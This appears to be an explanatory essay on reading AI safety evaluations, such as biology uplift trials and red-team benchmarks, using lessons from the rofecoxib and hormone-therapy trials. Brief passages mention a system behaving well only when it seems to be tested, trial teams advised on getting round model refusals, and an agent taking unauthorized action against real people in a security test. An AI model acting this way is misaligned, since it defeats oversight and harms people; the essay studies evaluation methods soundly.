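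A trial can cost less than a benchmark, so money is not the main obstacle. A researcher who helped set up the Active Site trial, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Adding another model costs little once the participants are there. The researcher personally proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks for the releases in between. That schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. A company can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so the trial has to happen before a downloadable model is released.

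### Dating a result and deciding when to retest

To judge whether a result is still current, readers need to know when researchers collected the data, not when they published it. METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November 2026, is a good example. It dates the observations to 23 September, specifies that they concern an early snapshot of the model, and points readers to a later assessment based on more information. Anyone who quotes a result should include the data collection date and the exact version tested.

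The next step is to list what the result depended on and, for each item, what change would require a new test.

| What the result depended on | Change in heart attack care | Change in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment or system | A different drug or dose | A new model version, new tools or different safeguards |
| What people have without it | Routine artery opening, statins | An "internet only" group that meets AI answers in every search |
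| The people | Patients who arrive with less heart damage | Users with months of practice |
| Results in the comparison group | Far fewer untreated patients die | Many more people succeed without AI |
| Willingness to be in the comparison group | Patients or doctors insist on the drug | People decline to join or hold back tasks |

The factors in the last two rows are useful because researchers can monitor them without a full trial. Deaths among heart attack patients had been falling for years before REDUCE-AMI, and the decline alone was a reason to check the old result. In a developer study, researchers can use a short questionnaire to find out how many developers are holding back tasks.

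Each trigger for repeating a study needs a numerical threshold. An evaluator might decide to repeat an uplift study if a new model beats the tested one by ten points on a related benchmark, if more than a tenth of the people invited refuse to work without AI, or if six months have passed. These figures are only examples. The evaluator should set the actual thresholds before the next model exists, because a company about to release a model has a reason to call any change small. The time limit is necessary because people may gain a lot from a new model that scores barely higher on the benchmark.

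Until the new test is done, we can partly judge which old findings still hold by how models tend to change. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a finding that a model gave little help with something dangerous goes out of date faster than a finding that it gave a lot. But a finding that a safeguard was weak can overstate the current risk if the developer has since fixed the weakness.

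## Reading a result that shows no effect or no failures

A finding that an AI model gave little help can go out of date quickly, but readers can also misread it when it is new. "We found no effect" describes only one set of data. In the Active Site trial, for example, the confidence interval included the possibility that AI more than doubled novices' chances of success. "Any effect is small" is a stronger claim, and it holds only if the confidence interval excludes large effects. "It is safe" is stronger again, because it also depends on how much harm is acceptable and on whether the study measured the harm that matters, in the people or uses at issue. Millions of Americans took rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, before anyone had evidence to support more than "we found no effect" on the heart.

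### What the rofecoxib trials could detect

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib was meant to give the same relief with less of this harm, but there was reason to worry about its effect on the heart. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping blood platelets from clumping, and rofecoxib does not have this effect on platelets. By 1998 Merck's scientists also had evidence that drugs of this type reduce a natural substance that keeps platelets from clumping, as the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told a US Senate hearing.

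The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. The approval studies included 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 took the drug, mostly for short periods. A six-week trial with a few hundred patients can show whether a drug relieves pain, but heart attacks are much rarer. Only 752 patients had taken one of the two lower doses for more than a year. In a later trial, people on a placebo had 0.78 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 a year. At that rate, 752 similar people would have about six events in a year, or about twelve if rofecoxib doubled the risk. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between two such groups about a quarter of the time, so a trial of this size would probably miss a doubling. Many of the studies also excluded people taking aspirin, who tend to have a higher risk of heart disease, which further reduced the number of events.

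In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib had a cardiovascular event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The observed risk was three times as high on rofecoxib, but with only 13 events, the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.45 to 130. The FDA's medical reviewer wrote that "a larger database will be needed" to settle the question. The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* also reports that reviewers found it hard to draw meaningful conclusions from so few events. Yet Sandra Kweder (2004), a senior FDA official, told the Senate hearing that the original data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". The increase in those data was not statistically significant, but the data did not rule out a large increase in risk.

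Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, over a median of nine months. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib also had more heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, because patients in it would have had to go without pain relief. Its data therefore could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

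Bombardier and colleagues described the difference as a lower rate with naproxen, reporting a relative risk of 0.2, which is equivalent to a roughly fivefold risk with rofecoxib. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, they attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart.

This explanation is unlikely, because naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five. Merck's own scientists had estimated aspirin's effect at 25 to 30 percent, and Psaty estimated naproxen's at 15 to 20 percent. Even at the lower end of VIGOR's interval, a ratio of 1.68, naproxen would have had to prevent 40 percent of heart attacks. In September 2001 the FDA called a Merck press release claiming a favourable cardiovascular safety profile for the drug "simply incomprehensible".

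*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that the published count also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, although at least two of the article's authors had known about them for months. The article had stated that the difference was not significant among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, which made the danger look confined to a small high-risk group. Without the three cases, the ratio for patients with no reason to take aspirin was 2.25, with an interval from 0.63 to 10.02, so the "not significant" result was compatible with a tenfold increase.

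APPROVe, a trial of whether three years of rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps from coming back, finally compared the drug with a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the results in 2,586 patients. In September 2004, the trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

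| Comparison | Events: rofecoxib against comparison group | Ratio of risks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week approval studies, placebo | 12 against 1 | 3.0 (0.45–130) |
| VIGOR, naproxen (heart attacks only) | 20 against 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| APPROVe, placebo, whole trial | 46 against 26 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |
| APPROVe, first 18 months | 22 against 20 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| APPROVe, months 19 to 36 | 24 against 6 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

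Over the whole trial, rofecoxib caused about seven extra events per 1,000 patients a year. Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the increase was not evident in the first 18 months, which a reader could easily take to mean that a year's use is safe. But the confidence interval for the relative risk in those months reaches 2.15, so the drug may have been as dangerous then as over the whole trial. The change over time was statistically significant in the first report, which gave some basis for the idea of a delayed risk, but longer follow-up did not support it. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found a hazard ratio of 1.79 that did not change substantially over time, and concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase.

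Before APPROVe, a pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients had found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo. A later pooled analysis (described in Medical Xpress, 2009) found a 35 percent higher risk in data collected by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The two analyses counted different outcomes, but their results need not conflict, because an analysis can easily fail to find a significant increase even when its best estimate is a 35 percent increase.

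### The rule of three

AI safety tests often end with no failures at all. There is then no ratio to calculate, but the number of trials still limits how high the failure rate could be. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the method to doctors in 1983:

1. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, then *n* independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. To find the upper bound, look for the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
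3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a system handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or roughly 3/520. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 5,700 failures. The true number might be zero, but 520 clean answers can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure per million uses would take about three million clean trials. Likewise, a side effect that none of the 752 long-term rofecoxib patients had could still affect one patient in 250, or 4,000 in a million.

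Converting the bound into failures per million uses also assumes that those uses resemble the test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The failure rate may be far below the bound for most users, who never ask for anything harmful, and far above it for attackers, who reword their requests until something works. Finding no failures on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is reason to think the system responds to both in the same way.

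### How far a clean result should change a belief

A *red-team test* is one in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur measures what a clean test is worth by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety. For a clean result,

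*likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky failure rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable failure rate)]^number of prompts*

Suppose that a risky system fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent. The risky system has a 59 percent chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 77 percent chance, so the ratio of the two chances is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing no failures, lower the chance that the system is risky from 50 percent to 44 percent. The result is only slightly more informative when the alternative is much safer, since the ratio falls only to 0.59 even if the alternative never fails.

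The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. If a risky system fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on half a percent, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the system is risky, and 458 cut them by a factor of ten. By the rule of three, a system with a 1 percent failure rate has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. AdvBench is large enough to meet all three standards, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

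Rarer failures require more clean prompts. Halving the odds takes 13,862 clean prompts if the risky rate is one in 10,000, and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur calculates that, with a practical limit of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds for failures rarer than about 14 per million, so developers need other kinds of evidence for these. That limit is an assumption, and a developer that can run more independent tests can halve the odds for somewhat rarer failures.

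One failure in 520 prompts can be stronger or weaker evidence than no failures. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each result, again assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often as a risky one.

| Risky system's failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When failures are rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If a risky system fails on 0.01 percent of prompts, a single failure in 520 prompts almost doubles the odds that the system is risky, while a clean result barely changes them. The two results are equally strong evidence when the risky system's failure rate is about 0.13 percent, and above that the clean result is stronger. At 1 percent, a single failure lowers the odds that the system is risky, because a risky system would be expected to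 fail about five times.

These ratios concern how often a system fails, not whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all. One reproducible failure nearly settles the second question, but if the output is rare, tests that find no failures provide almost no evidence that the system can't produce it.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Skilled red-teamers change their approach after each answer, so Kaur treats a whole campaign of attacks as one trial and asks how often it would succeed against an unsafe system and against a safe one. With invented rates of 90 percent and 10 percent, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence if the risky system fails on 0.1 percent of prompts.

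A high success rate against unsafe systems does not by itself make a failed campaign good evidence of safety. If the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones, the ratio is 0.67, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the sharper method. If both rates are 90 percent, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign provides no evidence either way. This could happen if graders count harmless answers as successful attacks. Readers therefore need evaluators to report the success rates against both safe and unsafe systems.

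To estimate the two rates, evaluators have to try their method on a model they know has the dangerous ability and on one they have good reason to consider acceptable. Kaur notes that developers often build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The rate for acceptable models is harder to establish because someone must first decide which models are acceptable.

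All of this assumes the trials are roughly independent, and prompts often aren't. Benchmark writers produce families of similar prompts by rewording a few templates, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 2 percent, or 20,000 failures per million uses. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

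Asking the same question several times causes a similar problem. Anthropic gave Claude 2 each of 328 prompts five times and reported in 2023 that four prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. The share of bad responses is closer to what a user would want to know, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

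The answers are even less independent if the system recognizes the test. A system that behaves well whenever it seems to be under evaluation may give 520 clean answers for that one reason. Adding more prompts of the same kind would then reveal almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

### Two null results from January 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study that found no statistically significant help from AI in planning a biological attack. The models tested are now obsolete, but both results show how much a reader's conclusion can depend on the summary.

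In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organized 45 researchers into 15 teams of three to play attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and eight experts scored its feasibility from 1 to 9. Each team produced one plan, so the comparison rests on 15 results rather than 45. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and such differences make a real effect harder to detect.

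According to a secondary account by AI CERTs, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a P value of 0.64. If the P value came from an ordinary comparison of averages, the 95% confidence interval extends about one point on either side of that difference. The study would then rule out an average improvement of several points, but not one of half a point.

Refusals make the result harder to interpret. RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on and received some advice on getting around them. A low score could mean that the model didn't know enough or that it refused to answer, and the result would apply to a model with its safeguards removed only in the first case. AI CERTs reports that the best plan came from a team that was good at getting around refusals and had plenty of experience with language models but none in biology. This suggests that refusals may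 have held other teams back, although one team out of 15 is weak evidence.

OpenAI reduced this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Experts who used it scored 0.82 points out of ten higher on completeness, and students 0.41 points higher, along with small gains in accuracy. With about 25 experts in each group, and assuming that scores varied by about two points between people, the confidence interval for the experts' 0.88-point gain in accuracy would run from about −0.2 to 2.0. OpenAI acknowledged that the result was inconclusive but summarized it as "at most a mild uplift". "At most" was too strong, because a gain of two points might not be mild.

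The claim drawn from RAND's result grew stronger as people restated it. The report's key findings include the narrow statement that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. RAND's abstract states that using the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which turns a result about plan scores into one about attacks. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". This version drops the word "measurably" and no longer limits the claim to the models of 2023. Mouton was more careful, and DailyAI quotes his warning that future models might be able to do what these could not.

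Mouton and colleagues also concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. This claim has some separate support, because no team wrote a workable plan. But only 11 teams used a model, so the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 24 percent on the success rate of such teams.

Both organizations have since published more worrying assessments. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, called for better safeguards. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), another RAND publication, went further and warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence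 that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These later judgements do not prove that the 2024 results were wrong. They concern newer models, and Brent and McKelvey argue partly from a historical case rather than from a repeat of RAND's experiment. Rofecoxib was the same chemical in 1999 and in 2004, so APPROVe could show directly what the approval trials had missed. Testing a 2025 model cannot show directly whether the 2024 studies missed something about the models of 2023, and how much those older models could have helped an attacker remains uncertain.

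## Reporting a result so that it is not stretched

Other people dropped the qualifiers from RAND's finding about biological attack plans as they restated it. Most people missed the hormone trial's most important qualifier, even though it was in the first public announcement.

### How NIH announced the hormone result

On 9 July 2002 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it had stopped the WHI's trial of the combined pill. The headline of NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002) gave two reasons, "Increased Breast Cancer Risk, Lack of Overall Benefit". In the fourth paragraph, the director of NHLBI, the NIH institute that ran the trial, called a 26 percent increase in breast cancer "too high a price to pay". The sixth paragraph ended by noting that the trial had not addressed short-term use for menopausal symptoms.

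The eighth paragraph quoted Jacques Rossouw, the WHI's acting director. He advised women taking the hormone pill to talk to their doctors, and said it might be reasonable to keep taking it for short-term relief of symptoms, since "the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks". Readers had to reach the eighteenth paragraph to learn that the increase in breast cancer meant 8 extra cases a year among 10,000 women.

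Rossouw's caveat was correct, but NIH undercut it in the next paragraph by reporting his view that the harms applied to all women, "irrespective of age, ethnicity, or prior disease status". CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, pointed out the conflict 15 years later. The two statements are compatible, though NIH did not explain how. A drug can raise the risk of breast cancer in every group of women and still be worth taking for those who get enough relief from it.

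Fred Hutch, the Seattle research centre that coordinated the trial, worded its own release differently that day. *NHLBI Stops Trial of Combined Hormone-Replacement Therapy* (2002) had no mention of cancer in its headline and put the lack of overall benefit ahead of breast cancer in the text.

The journal article had a similar problem with placement. The abstract of *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* gives both relative and absolute risks and limits its conclusion to preventing disease, but it doesn't mention symptoms. The sentence about symptoms is near the end of the article, so a doctor who read only the abstract would have missed it.

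### What newspapers, patients and doctors took from it

The evidence that press exaggeration caused what followed is poor. *Drug Maker Should Take Chill Pill* (Women's eNews, 2002) examined five large US newspapers for a week and found that they followed NIH's release closely, often word for word, with little hype. *Did News Reporters Get It Right?* (Canales, Breslau and colleagues, 2008) studied 198 articles from 22 US newspapers and found that they consistently and accurately reported the main finding, that risks outweighed benefits. When the articles gave numbers, they used absolute risk more often than relative risk.

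Accurate coverage could still leave out the study's scope. The *New York Times* headline "Study Is Halted Over Rise Seen in Cancer Risk" was true but did not mention that the study was about prevention. Tara Parker-Pope, a reporter who later investigated the coverage, told Gillette in a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview that the problem began with how the information was released.

Most of the public didn't retain even the main finding. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Health News Index* (2002) surveyed 1,208 adults nine to eleven days after the announcement. Only 35 percent correctly identified what the study had found, 43 percent said they didn't know, and 10 percent thought it had found more benefits than expected. Among women, 41 percent answered correctly. The survey's correct answer was that researchers had halted the study because women on the drugs had more breast cancer and heart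 disease. That answer didn't mention why the women were taking the drugs, so even people who answered correctly may not have known that the trial concerned prevention. Two years later, a minority of 781 women aged 40 to 60 knew the results, according to HealthDay's *Many Women Unfamiliar with 'Women's Health' Findings*.

Women's behaviour changed much more than their knowledge. The Women's Health Initiative's *Comments on FDA Panel on Menopause and Hormone Replacement Therapy for Women* reports that hormone use among American women aged 52 to 64 fell from 38.5 percent in 2001–2002 to 4.5 percent in 2017–2020. The use of estrogen alone for symptoms also fell markedly, though the trial whose results were announced in 2002 hadn't tested it. The announcement can't account for the whole decline, because new warning labels and the estrogen-only results followed. But many women reacted at once.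 *The HRT furore* (Patel, Norton and MacMahon, 2002) reports that in Australia, family doctors and cancer helplines were inundated with calls, and sales of the most commonly prescribed products fell 30 percent.

Canales and colleagues call it an important oversight that no communication was aimed specifically at medical practitioners. Some doctors applied the result too widely, and others rejected it. In *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2011), Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues wrote that about half of US gynaecologists still distrusted the WHI's results. They also found signs that industry funding might be connected with the favourable tone of some articles on hormones.

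### The argument among the investigators

Robert Langer, one of the WHI's principal investigators, made the harshest criticisms. In his account, quoted in IMS Menopause Live's *Langer's insights on the WHI study* (2017), a small group wrote the paper without consulting the investigators who ran the clinics. Most of those investigators first saw it on 27 June 2002, already typeset, at a meeting in Chicago. They hurriedly drafted changes to its tone and interpretation and sent them to the journal by courier, but the issue had already been printed. They then argued over the draft press release, but the programme office's wording prevailed. Langer thinks the release's headline exploited women's fear of breast cancer and ensured that emotion would drive the discussion.

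Rossouw told CMAJ that the group had kept the results secret so that participants wouldn't learn them from an unofficial source. He acknowledged that it had wanted "the widest possible exposure", because doctors were giving older women hormones to protect their hearts and the hormones didn't do so. He agreed that many people now wrongly believe hormones are dangerous in general, but he blamed scary headlines and said that medical societies were responsible for correcting doctors' practice. NIH bears more responsibility than he allowed, because newspapers had followed the release closely.

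Langer's statistical criticisms are weaker. The announcement was poorly worded, but the harm it reported was real. Langer argued that the increase in breast cancer was not significant and came from an unexplained low rate among women in the placebo group who had used hormones before the trial. The first published interval did start at 1.00, but according to the WHI's comments, the test chosen in advance for breast cancer had crossed its stopping limit, with a P value of 0.001. After 20 years, breast cancer was also more common with the pill among women who had never used hormones before the trial (hazard ratio 1.21, interval 1.05 to 1.40).

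Both sides have since stretched results. CMAJ repeats an estimate that as many as 91,610 American women died prematurely over ten years because they avoided estrogen. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) objects to a similar estimate of 50,000 deaths because that estimate relies on a reduction in mortality among younger women that was not statistically significant. Yet the WHI's *WHI Response to NYT article* (2023) states that the fall in hormone use among older women "undoubtedly" saved millions of lives. The combined-pill trial found no difference in deaths from all causes, so it does not support that figure.

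### How 26 percent and 8 in 10,000 describe the same finding

Each year, about 30 of every 10,000 women on placebo developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 38 on the pill.

- Relative increase: (38 − 30) ÷ 30, or about 27 percent. (The published 26 percent comes from the hazard ratio, which takes account of timing.)
- Absolute increase: 38 − 30, or 8 extra cases per 10,000 women a year, which is 0.08 percentage points.

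The relative figure doesn't show how common the disease is. If only 3 women in 10,000 developed it without the pill, a 26 percent increase would mean less than one extra case. The absolute figure leaves out how many women take the pill. NIH estimated that 6 million American women were taking the combination, so at the trial's rate it would cause about 4,800 extra breast cancers a year. Rossouw said in the release that a small risk to one woman could add up to tens of thousands of serious events across the population.

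Reporting a relative risk rather than an absolute one affects decisions. Patel and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers asked family doctors whether they would prescribe a preventive treatment with negligible side effects. Of those given only relative risks, 91 percent said yes, compared with 63 percent of those given absolute risks. That trial concerned a benefit, but relative figures can presumably make a harm look larger too. An Australian newspaper's economics editor suspected that many women had read "26 percent" as a one-in-four chance of getting breast cancer.

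A survey of 1,076 women in Florida offers weak support for his suspicion. UF Health's *Women misinterpret health benefits, hazards of hormone therapy* reports that 53 percent thought hormones increased breast cancer by 10 to 30 percent a year, when the true figure was 0.08 percent. But a woman who correctly remembered the 26 percent relative increase might well have chosen the same answer. Only about one in six of the women who were sent the survey replied, and it didn't show where their beliefs came from. The doctors' trial is better evidence because it varied the presentation directly.

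Patel and colleagues recommend giving both relative and absolute effects, because relative effects usually carry over better to patients with a different baseline risk, and weighing harms against benefits requires absolute effects. They also wanted press releases to give the range of uncertainty, which for breast cancer ran from no extra cases to about 17 extra per 10,000 women a year.

The same advice applies to AI results. Suppose a new safeguard cuts harmful answers from 2 to 1 per 10,000 requests. A developer could truthfully say that it halves the rate, and a critic that it changes one answer in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, it would also prevent 10,000 harmful answers daily. A reader needs both rates and the number of requests to see that all three statements describe the same change.

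### How METR worded its developer finding

METR faced a similar choice in 2025, when its trial found that experienced developers took longer with AI. It expected many people to see only the main chart, shared without the paper. The paper's title would have been a neutral heading for the chart, but it did not state the result, so people would have supplied their own interpretation.

The main alternative title used the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup". METR had stronger evidence for that claim than for the slowdown, and thought it more likely to hold in other settings. It rejected the alternative because the slowdown was a real, measured effect that should be stated clearly. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and METR's earlier work suggested the same. If those beliefs were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have misled readers.

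Many readers of METR's paper on how long a task AI systems can complete took its trend to cover all tasks, though METR claimed it only for software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. The hormone trial's caveat about symptoms was similarly lost in a part of the text that few people read. METR applied this lesson when it titled a later paper. It started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context to the title and subtitle as would fit, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the numbers of developers and tasks.

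*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* is also a well-chosen title because it includes the date of the tools and the kind of developer, so even someone who sees only the citation learns part of the result's scope. The WHI paper's title mentions healthy postmenopausal women but not that the trial tested prevention, so a healthy woman of 52 with severe hot flashes could reasonably think the paper was about her.

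It's hard to tell how well METR's precautions worked. Some posts later presented its follow-up study as proof of a productivity boost, although METR had called the data unreliable. The posts show that a caveat from the original researchers won't stop someone from quoting the number alone, but they were about a different study, so they don't show that the chart's title failed. A proper test would be to count how many articles about the first trial mentioned experienced developers and early-2025 tools, as Canales and colleagues did for hormones.

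### Writing a scope statement

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for claims from uplift studies. The writer fills in the population and task, the AI access participants were assigned, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison, the study period, and the limit beyond which the claim needs more evidence. If a claim can't be put in this form, it probably goes beyond the study. For example, "AI slows down developers" doesn't fit the template because it doesn't specify which AI or which developers.

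Two other standards specify details to report. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of medicine's main checklist for reporting trials, adds 14 items for trials of AI in medical care, including the version of the algorithm, how the researchers handled updates and how people used the system. STREAM, published in 2025, sets reporting criteria in six areas for chemical and biological evaluations. It focuses on benchmarks and excludes uplift trials, so an organization that publishes both kinds of result needs more than one standard.

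These standards and the hormone case suggest the following method.

1. Fill in the template with the exact model version, its safeguards and tools, and the dates of data collection. For a benchmark or behaviour test, replace the people with the number and kind of questions or scenarios, and the human outcome with the share of answers or runs.
2. Give the counts or rates in both groups, the difference between them and its interval. Add the relative effect if readers will apply the result to people with a different baseline risk.
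3. Name the decision the study was meant to inform, and any important outcome it did not measure. For the WHI this would have been "prevention of disease, not relief of symptoms".
4. Write down the exaggerated version that people are most likely to repeat. Reactions to earlier work are a good guide, as METR found. Then put the words that block it into the main sentence, where a person quoting the result is less likely to drop them.
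5. State what evidence would justify a wider claim.

The guidelines recommend a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant". METR's interval of 2 to 39 percent corresponds to a P value of about 0.03, so by this standard the evidence for a slowdown was suggestive, and "AI Slows Down Developers" was too confident even with its context. The guidelines also recommend basing the strength of a claim on how far outsiders have been able to check it, from seeing what the researchers did to repeating the study with new participants.

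### One headline rewritten

The invented headline "AI chatbots don't help amateurs make viruses, study finds" would stretch the result of the Active Site laboratory trial. The trial tested the leading models of mid-2025, not AI chatbots in general. "Don't help" is also too strong, because the result was inconclusive and didn't prove that the models had no effect. "Make viruses" suggests a complete and possibly dangerous process, but participants did separate tasks with a harmless virus.

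In a 2025 trial, novices with that year's leading AI models were no more likely to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus than novices with only the internet (4 of 77 against 5 of 76). But so few succeeded that AI could still have doubled a novice's chance of success.

Researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to eight weeks to complete three tasks that stood in for building a harmless virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters off, and half had only the internet. Four of 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. The completion rate was about 1 percentage point lower with AI, with an interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. People with AI tended to get further in the individual tasks, which suggests that it helped modestly. The trial did not include experts, people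 with months of practice or later models, so a decision about any of these needs new evidence.

**As one table row:**

| People | AI system | Comparison | Outcome | Result | Date | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 laboratory novices | Leading models, safety filters off | Internet only | All three core tasks completed | 5.2% against 6.6%; relative chance 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Summer 2025 | Experts, long practice, later models, dangerous viruses |

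The sentence matters most of the three because people will quote it alone. It is much longer than the headline, and an editor will want something shorter. "No clear gain for novices using 2025 AI in virus lab trial" keeps the people, the date and the uncertainty in twelve words.

### Whether caveats weaken warnings

Someone who has found a real danger may object that such careful reporting gives readers excuses to ignore it. Rossouw defended the 2002 announcement partly on the grounds that only a strong message could change an established practice. The experiment on family doctors gives the objection some support, because absolute figures made the doctors less willing to act. The same could happen with a warning about a rare but serious harm.

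A caveat is a claim too, and it can do damage if it lacks evidence. The VIGOR researchers suggested, with little evidence, that naproxen explained the difference in heart attacks, which made rofecoxib look less dangerous. Similarly, researchers should not write "the model may only have been role-playing" in a report unless they have some reason to believe it.

A report can describe what was tested without speculating about why the result might not count, and the description often makes a warning stronger. "Claude Mythos 5, with open internet access and its misuse safeguards off, took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a July 2026 security test" is harder to dismiss as hype than "AI agents attack people." Other testers can also use the details to decide which conditions to change first.

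Long lists of limitations are a problem because they give trivial doubts as much space as the one that would change a decision. The sentence that states the result should include the limitation that matters most for the decision, and the next sentence should say what the result already justifies. Rossouw's 2002 advice to women on hormone therapy did both, but NIH put it in the eighth paragraph of its press release.

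## Deciding what to do on evidence that may not carry over

However carefully a result is worded, someone has to decide what to do about it, often before anyone knows where else it applies. After the combined-pill trial, the FDA had to decide what to print on the labels of every hormone product for menopause, although the WHI had results for only one of them.

### The boxed warning and its removal

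In 2003 the agency put a *boxed warning*, its most prominent safety warning, on all of them, as Dopico recounts in *The HRT Boomerang* (2026). Such a warning doesn't ban a drug, and doctors could still prescribe hormones for hot flashes, but use fell steeply at every age, according to survey figures that the Women's Health Initiative's steering committee cites.

| Age | Share using hormones, 2001–2002 | Share using hormones, 2017–2020 | Relative fall |
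|---|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 26.2% | 9.4% | 64% |
| 52 to 64 | 38.5% | 4.5% | 88% |
| Over 65 | 23.2% | 4.3% | 81% |

The trial's conclusion about preventing disease mattered most for the oldest group, but hormone use fell most among women aged 52 to 64, who more often need relief from symptoms. The surveys can't show how much of the fall the label caused, because the announcement and the news coverage came before it. Medical schools also cut back their training on menopause. The Menopause Society kept recommending hormones for hot flashes, but by 2020 use among younger women had not recovered.

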